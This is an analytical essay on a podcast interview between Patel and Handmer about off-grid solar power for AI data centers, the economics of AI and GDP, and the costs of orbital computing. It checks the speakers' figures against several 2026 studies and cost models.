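Someone who works in solar project finance had already objected to these prices when Handmer used them in earlier writing. They had just seen quotes of 30 cents a watt for modules, because tariffs and import restrictions keep the cheapest ones out of the US, and put large finished projects at $1.10 to $1.20 a watt. Labor was making installation more expensive. Handmer's defenders usually reply that these prices are for solar farms on the grid, and include connection equipment and permits that an off-grid site can skip.

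That argument has some merit. Panels produce direct current (DC), batteries store it and chips run on it, while the grid uses alternating current. The January 2026 model keeps everything in DC, so the site needs no inverters to convert the power. Newkirk and colleagues found that this cuts the cost of energy by 18% on average, about half from lower losses and half from buying less equipment. They warn that some of the protective equipment is not yet on the market and that most electricians know only alternating current. An 18% saving is also far short of the drop from a dollar to 20 cents, and the rest has to come from much cheaper frames, wiring and labor. Handmer's company, Terraform, is trying to achieve this, so his price is better understood as a target than as a quote.

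Handmer can reply that none of this matters much, because the chips cost $250 billion and their owners care about availability. When Patel asked why Meta or Microsoft would hire 30,000 people to cover a desert in panels instead of buying 50 gas turbines, Handmer answered that someone else would outbid them for the turbines. A delay would mean lost rent, which can be estimated from the simulations. Newkirk and colleagues value computing at $2.40 per H100 per hour, the going rental rate, and use about 1.3 kW of design load for each chip. At those figures, a 5 GW site would hold 3.8 million H100s, which would rent for $80 billion a year. With solar at a dollar a watt and Handmer's other inputs unchanged, the solar site would cost $37 billion more than a gas one, and it would make up the difference by opening five and a half months sooner.

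They assume that solar takes two years to build and a gas turbine plant takes four, including the wait for turbines. Solar is rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. When they include the value of the lost computing, it is the cheapest in 85% of locations. That share falls to about 55% if the gas plant takes three years.

This is the best support Handmer's case has, but the simulations omit the most important competitors, the reciprocating engines and fuel cells that many buyers now use instead of turbines. The two-year schedule also assumes that the developer has no trouble getting land and that the site is around 131 MW, while a five-gigawatt site would be 38 times larger.

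### Backup generators

Most people who have worked on this problem would keep some gas or diesel on site. Patel cited a blog post by Austin Vernon, who argued that if generators supply 10% of the energy during winter, the site needs 60% fewer panels. In Handmer's example, that would cut the panels from 10 MW to 4 MW and remove the entire overbuild. Handmer agreed that there is a balance. The designer takes a year of sunshine data and adds panels, batteries or a generator until the simulated site reaches the availability it needs. Many mixes cost about the same.

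Whether backup generators are worth having also depends on the price of solar. Suppose the 5 GW site has 20 GW of panels, the same batteries, and enough turbines at $2,500 per kilowatt to carry the full load. By Vernon's 60% figure, this design needs 30 GW fewer panels than the all-solar one. The turbines and ten years of occasional gas cost about $15 billion. At 20 cents a watt, those 30 GW of panels would cost only $6 billion, so Handmer is right to leave the turbines out. At a dollar a watt, they would cost $30 billion, so the turbines would save $15 billion. The break-even price is around 50 cents a watt, and cheap diesel generators or a smaller battery would lower it. Handmer's preference for 100% solar therefore follows from his confidence in cheap solar, and someone who expects to pay today's American prices should want the generators.

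*Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, an article in North American Clean Energy by employees of Scale Microgrids, the software company Paces and the payments company Stripe, reports that a system with 90% solar costs $23 per megawatt-hour more than gas alone, while one with 44% solar costs about the same as gas. For a 5 GW site, the extra $23 comes to about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the cost of the chips. According to the article, a well-planned project could go from concept to operation in 12 to 18 months, while a new gas plant would take at least three years. It says nobody had built such a system at scale because of habit and the difficulty of financing the first one.

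A backup plant brings back the turbine problem because it needs enough capacity to run the site on a dark day, even if it burns little fuel over the year. Using engines instead of turbines avoids that problem. But if a company already has a gas line and enough engines to run the whole site, the only reasons to add a solar farm would be to cut fuel costs or emissions, and Handmer didn't base his argument on either.

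### Batteries instead of power lines

Patel asked why the slow growth of transmission lines wouldn't hold solar back. Handmer replied that "batteries actually do the same job that the grid does". The grid moves electricity from where it is cheap to where it is expensive. A battery does this across time, charging at midday and discharging at dusk. It can do this perhaps 300 days a year, whereas the most expensive high-voltage lines run full only on rare days of very high demand. As people install batteries, those lines carry less electricity and earn less, while their upkeep gets more expensive. Handmer expects the average distance between generation and use to fall "pretty radically".

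Handmer is right that batteries can replace a power line for the daily cycle, which is where most of the money in storage is. They are a poor replacement during a long spell of bad weather, when they run down and only power from somewhere sunnier, or from another fuel, will help. In his own design, 30 GW of the 50 GW of panels are there because the site has neither a line nor a generator. He suggested selling the surplus power to a nearby town at almost no marginal cost, but that takes a cable and inverters, which his later DC design omits to save money.

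Others think leaving the grid is a mistake. An interviewee in Yale Environment 360's *Batteries Can, and Should, Power Data Centers* (2026) says that connecting to the grid is far more cost-effective than going alone, and that companies go alone because it "feels very macho". The batteries proposed there would help data centers join the grid. Curcio's *Beyond the Grid* (2026) compares nine kinds of on-site power with a grid whose price rises as data centers use more of it, and concludes that "nothing beats the wire". In that comparison, a combined-cycle gas plant generates power at $47 per megawatt-hour, but the energy costs the site about $114 after adding everything else it needs, including standby charges.

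These arguments are about cost, but the problem with the grid is delay. SemiAnalysis describes utilities that promise a data center 500 MW in 2027, then move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. A two-year wait would cost far more in idle chips than the grid saves on electricity. In the Newkirk simulations, the grid is still the better choice in some places when speed and cost are considered together, including Maine, Georgia and East Texas, where connection takes about three years or less.

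### Environmental review

Handmer told Patel that tariffs are "neither here nor there" and that environmental regulation actively stops the US from building renewable energy. He meant mainly the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it. He said a developer who wants to put solar on remote private land will "probably end up triggering NEPA" and face a four-year review. He would exempt solar altogether, or let developers put money in escrow to pay for removing the panels after 20 years.

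Four years was a fair figure for a full environmental impact statement, the slowest kind of review. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Most projects need only a shorter assessment, and in 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for full statements and one year for assessments. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases, and the Council withdrew its government-wide rules.

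NEPA also applies only where the federal government is involved, through its land, its money or a permit. Handmer prefers private land in the backwoods of Texas, connected to nothing but an optical fiber. About 95% of West Texas is privately owned, according to North American Clean Energy. Such a site may still need a federal permit if it disturbs protected wetlands or species, but NEPA would often not apply. Handmer's most vivid example was a biologist paid $10,000 to find a tuft of grass that a rare bee might eat on a 40-acre industrial plot in the desert. He had been complaining about southern California, where state law requires its own review.

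But the federal government owns most of Nevada, which he also mentioned. In July 2025, a month before the interview, the Interior Department began sending decisions on solar and wind projects to the Secretary's office for extra review. Shorter NEPA deadlines don't help a developer whose application is waiting for that review.

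## Energy, economic growth and computing in space

About fifty minutes into the interview, Patel granted that AI would eventually get much of its power from the sun, and asked what civilization would look like by then. Handmer answered "Kardashev Level 1". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by their energy use, and a level 1 civilization uses all the energy that reaches its planet. Patel wanted to discuss an earlier period first, the 2030s, with several companies building sites of 5 or 10 GW, and to work out what would make so much computing worth paying for.

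### Wages as a lower bound

Patel began by pointing out how little AI earned in August 2025. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 to 20 billion a year, and he said McDonald's and the department store chain Kohl's both made more. But workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. He argued that AI that could do any human job would be worth at least that much, and that AI that did only white-collar work would still be worth tens of trillions.

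The revenue figure is badly out of date. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, though that is still only one six-hundredth of Patel's wage total.

The $60 trillion figure for labor income is about right, since world output is around $115 trillion a year and labor earns slightly more than half of it. It is less clearly a lower bound on what AI might add to output. In the standard textbook model of production, doubling the workforce without adding buildings or machines raises output by about 43%, or $50 trillion. To add more than $60 trillion, AI would have to more than double the labor supply or come with a lot of new equipment. Patel expected both, so his lower bound is reasonable for output, but it gives little indication of what AI companies would earn.

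Handmer thought payroll would understate AI's economic value, just as the wages of men with wheelbarrows would understate the value of Caterpillar, which makes earthmoving machines. Before the Industrial Revolution, the limit on useful work was how many oats a horse or a person could digest. Engines removed that limit, and the economy grew beyond what muscle could have supported. He expects AI to do the same for thinking, as writing, printing and computers already have to some extent.

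He also saw why this might not make AI companies rich. If AI completely takes over a kind of work, the labs compete only with each other, and the price falls to a small multiple of the cost of running the chips. His example was an AI researcher paid $200,000 a year who manages maybe ten hours of good thinking a week. An equally capable AI would be worth much more, because its owner can copy it, but might sell for much less. Renting an H100 chip all year costs about $21,000 at the going rate of $2.40 an hour. If one chip could do the researcher's job, competition might push the price of that work down by about 90%.

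### Does AI break GDP?

Patel took this further, crediting the engineer James Bradbury and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gets the data center full of geniuses he has predicted, GDP would count the chips and energy that go in and the tokens that come out. Both would cost little compared with the value of what the geniuses achieve. If the geniuses also replace well-paid people, nominal GDP might fall while civilization produces far more. Patel concluded that energy use might be a better measure of an economy's size.

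Nominal GDP adds up spending at current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Suppose 3,000 AIs replace 1,000 researchers paid $200,000 each, and each AI does one researcher's work for $21,000. Spending on research falls from $200 million to $63 million, but the amount of research triples, and real GDP should reflect the increase. So Patel's claim, which he limited to nominal GDP, is much weaker than the episode's chapter title, "GDP is broken", suggests. Whether nominal GDP falls for long also depends partly on central banks, which would normally respond to falling prices by cutting interest rates or creating money.

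Real GDP is also flawed, because statisticians would have to recognize that the AI and the researcher provide the same service, and they struggle to account for new and free products. In experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that a typical Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month, but GDP includes only what advertisers pay. Patel made the same complaint about the internet, and it also applies to cheap AI.

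In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a different reason why growth might disappoint. When automation makes some goods very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth then depends on whatever is still essential and hard to improve. For example, an economy with unlimited legal advice and a housing shortage might grow slowly. GDP figures showing that slow growth would be correct, because additional legal advice would be worth little.

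Energy use is a worse measure than real GDP for most purposes, because it counts what an economy uses up rather than what it produces. The United States used slightly less energy in 2024 than in 2007, while its real GDP grew by almost 40%. Patel gave the best counterexample a few minutes later, when he said a human brain does the work of an H100 on a fiftieth of the power. If chips became that efficient and people did no more computing with them, his measure would show the AI economy shrinking by 98%. The measure works only if demand for thinking grows fast enough to use every watt available. Patel leaned toward that assumption, though he acknowledged that the value of extra thinking might decline at some point.

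### The comparison with oil

Handmer and Patel both used oil to show that something cheap can be very valuable. Handmer said the world spends about $8 trillion a year on oil, and would spend $800 trillion if oil cost as much per joule as food. Patel said oil is about 1% of GDP, yet oil shocks cause double-digit falls in GDP.

Handmer and Patel both misstate the size of the oil market. The world uses roughly 103 million barrels a day, which at $70 a barrel comes to $2.6 trillion a year, or 2.3% of world output. Handmer's figure of $8 trillion, about 7% of output, is about three times too high, and Patel's is less than half what it should be. Handmer's hundredfold price gap between food and fuel is accurate for a Big Mac, which he mentioned, but not for "the cheapest food", because flour and rice cost only a few times as much per joule as gasoline. American GDP fell by about 3% after the 1973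 oil shock, not by double digits.

Their point still holds. The share of income people spend on oil is a fair guide to the cost of losing a little oil, but losing most of it would cost far more than that share suggests, because nothing else could quickly replace it. The same could become true of AI once companies depend on it.

### Minds per acre

Patel then reasoned that if solar becomes the main source of power, the price of thought will depend on how much land it takes to power a chip. Handmer started from 10 acres per megawatt and counted each H100, which uses a kilowatt, as one person. A megawatt then supports 1,000 people, and he concluded that "one acre is a thousand humans' worth of cognition". He forgot to divide by the 10 acres, so the correct figure is 100 H100s, or 100 people, per acre.

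An H100 uses 50 times as much power as a human brain (1,000 watts versus 20), so Patel multiplied his mistaken figure of 1,000 H100s per acre by 50 and got "50,000 AI souls off of one acre". The correct figure is 5,000. Handmer thought the number could easily be much higher, because transistors are so much faster than neurons.

The mistake is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing matches a brain. In his 2024 blog post, Handmer had equated one brain with 1,000 H100s instead of one, and at that rate an acre supports a tenth of a person. Part of the gap arises because he credited the H100 with 60 trillion operations a second, roughly its speed in high-precision arithmetic. It performs nearly 1,000 trillion at the lower precision common in AI. The rest comes from uncertainty in neuroscience. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation,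 estimated that matching a brain takes roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If an H100 performs 10^15, an acre supports between 1 and 10,000 people.

Handmer also said that an acre used this way is worth far more than the best farmland, and this claim doesn't depend on brains. At $2.40 an hour each, 100 H100s bring in $2.1 million a year. Most of that has to pay for the chips, but an acre of American corn brings in only about $1,000 before costs. The 2024 post extrapolated from this incentive and estimated that solar panels would cover the planet, including the oceans, in about 20 years.

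### A square meter of silicon

Patel asked what 2035 would look like if AI were limited only by how fast people could deploy it. Handmer responded by describing the least material a computer needs, which he said was a big slab of cheap silicon to generate power and a small slab of expensive silicon to compute. He said a computer on Earth also needs a battery, but one in constant sunlight in space needs only the two slabs.

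He pictured both parts on a single wafer as thin as paper. It would sail on the pressure of sunlight, steer with built-in liquid-crystal panels that change how it reflects light, and communicate with neighboring wafers by laser. One square meter would hold one human mind, which he called "my final form." Manufacturers would extract silicon from ordinary rock and purify it. He said a new silicon refinery takes about 18 months to set up, and that abundant solar power might allow faster methods that waste more energy.

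Handmer said his estimate of one square meter of solar panel per mind assumed "a little bit of software improvement", and Patel teased him for it. Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so a square meter of 25% efficient panel produces about 340 watts. That is a third of what an H100 draws, so the estimate is roughly plausible if one H100 equals one person. By the 2024 figure, each mind would need 700 kW and about 2,000 square meters, though Handmer said that the area was the variable.

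Heat is a less obvious problem. A thin black sheet facing the sun at Earth's distance settles at about 58°C, cool enough for chips. But paper-thin silicon conducts very little heat sideways. A small chip in the middle that used all 340 watts would have to be thousands of degrees hotter than the edges to shed its heat, so it would melt. The designer would need to spread the computing across the whole sheet or add something to carry the heat.

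### Handmer's changing view of space

Handmer had been much more skeptical about space in 2024, when he wrote that power and water were thousands of times easier to get on Earth and that it was hard to imagine space becoming cheaper than spare land. In the interview, he described orbit as the long-run location for AI but gave no date or price. By January 2026, around the time of his model for ground sites, he estimated that producing a token in orbit would cost about twice as much as on the ground, but thought the business could still be profitable.

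His estimate of the cost of computing in orbit may have changed less than his conclusion. In 2024 he estimated $10 a watt for a satellite to carry the chips and $30 a watt to launch it. With chips at $50, that makes $90 a watt, compared with about $60 for a data center on the ground including its solar panels and batteries. So he already thought orbit would cost about one and a half times as much. He seems to have changed his mind about whether the extra cost matters, and his argument that AI companies care about getting power rather than its price applies to orbit as well as to Texas.

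Patel was more skeptical in his notes on orbital data centers, published in February 2026, in which he thanked Handmer and others for help. Energy is only about 15% of the cost of a data center and chips are about 70%, so even free power would save little, and nobody can replace a chip that fails in orbit. He estimated that a satellite could carry 85 watts of computing per kilogram. SpaceX is aiming for 150 tons per launch of Starship, its largest rocket, or about 13 MW of computing. Patel rounded this down to 10 MW. At that capacity, launching 100 GW in a year would take 10,000 flights, or more than one an hour.

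He wrote the notes around an interview with Elon Musk, who had made a very different forecast. *To Boldly Go*, a study for SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), quotes Musk's prediction on the podcast that within five years SpaceX would launch "more AI in space than the cumulative total on Earth" every year, by which he meant a few hundred gigawatts. Musk and Handmer both start from a power shortage, with turbines sold out and the grid full, but Musk thinks permits and tariffs also rule out solar on the ground.

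Patel answered that a terawatt of solar would cover about 30,000 square miles, or 1% of the United States. His figure leaves out Handmer's overbuild, which would raise it to 75,000 square miles, about the size of Nebraska. Even so, Patel found it hard to believe that the world could make a terawatt of advanced chips but not put up enough solar panels. This is the strongest objection to Musk's argument, and it supports Handmer's case for computing on the ground.

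### Two estimates of the cost

Forethought published a cost model in May 2026. It assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, about half what Patel and Handmer assumed, and compares total cost over five years.

| Design for 1 GW | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with enough batteries to run alone | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, off-grid solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
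| Orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 a kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 a kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Launch costs about $1,500 a kilogram today. Forethought estimates that SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times to bring this down to $100, and the two cheaper orbital designs also assume lighter equipment. Handmer's all-solar design is closest to the most expensive ground option, so orbital computing would become cheaper than his design before it became cheaper than ground designs that keep some gas. The model accounts for the fact that nobody can repair chips in orbit. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a satellite loses 38% of its computing in five years.

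Nishball and colleagues published less favorable numbers in June. They estimate that a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 would cost $8.64 per chip per hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. After allowing for failures and radiation, the costs are $10.91 and $2.49, or more than four times as much in orbit. They expect orbit to cost about 30% more than the ground by the early 2030s and the same around 2040. In a separate "Elon Musk" scenario, where construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and stays low, orbit costs nearly the same as the ground by the early 2030s.

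The two models agree more than their headlines suggest. Nishball and colleagues report that SpaceX envisions a future Starship price of $250 a kilogram, and at that price Forethought also finds orbit 28% more expensive than the grid. The models differ mostly on how soon and how far launch prices will fall. Forethought thinks orbit could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but it expects little of the world's computing to be there before 2030.

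They also disagree about cooling. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Nishball and colleagues call this the largest structural constraint and note that the International Space Station's radiators could cool only half of one modern rack. Forethought calculates that light carbon-fiber panels running at higher temperatures would shed about 13 times as much heat per kilogram, at 2 to 5% of the total cost. Nobody has flown such radiators at the scale required, so Forethought's figure is the less certain of the two.

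For the next few years, the chip shortage probably matters more than any of this. Nishball and colleagues expect there to be tens of gigawatts more capacity on the ground than chipmakers can fill, and satellites need the same chips.

### What is in orbit by December 2026

Very little computing hardware is in orbit so far. The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one H100 GPU in 2025, and Forethought reports that a Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them. Starcloud has since raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, but Dina (2026) reports in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company will struggle to book launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

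On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's much larger plan, Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data center satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Musk's five-year forecast ends in early 2031, so SpaceX could miss it completely and still keep its license. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' applications.

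SpaceX plans to launch the first Starmind satellite in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026). It will carry Kyber Galaxy, a computer with 72 Nvidia chips. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes the computer as a joint design by SpaceX and Nvidia. A current Nvidia rack with 72 chips draws about 140 kW. If each satellite drew the same amount, a gigawatt would take about 7,000 satellites.

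Launches are the nearer limit. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, while SpaceX says in its filing to sell shares that its goal of 100 GW a year needs thousands. Forethought estimates that 145 launches could carry roughly 0.5 GW of computing. At Patel's figure of 10 MW per launch, they would carry about 1.5 GW. Starship had reached orbit only twice when Canales wrote. Canales, who used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license, expects a pilot fleet at most. He cites four cost models in which computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than three times as much as on the ground. Handmer's estimate of twice the cost is toward the lower end of that range.
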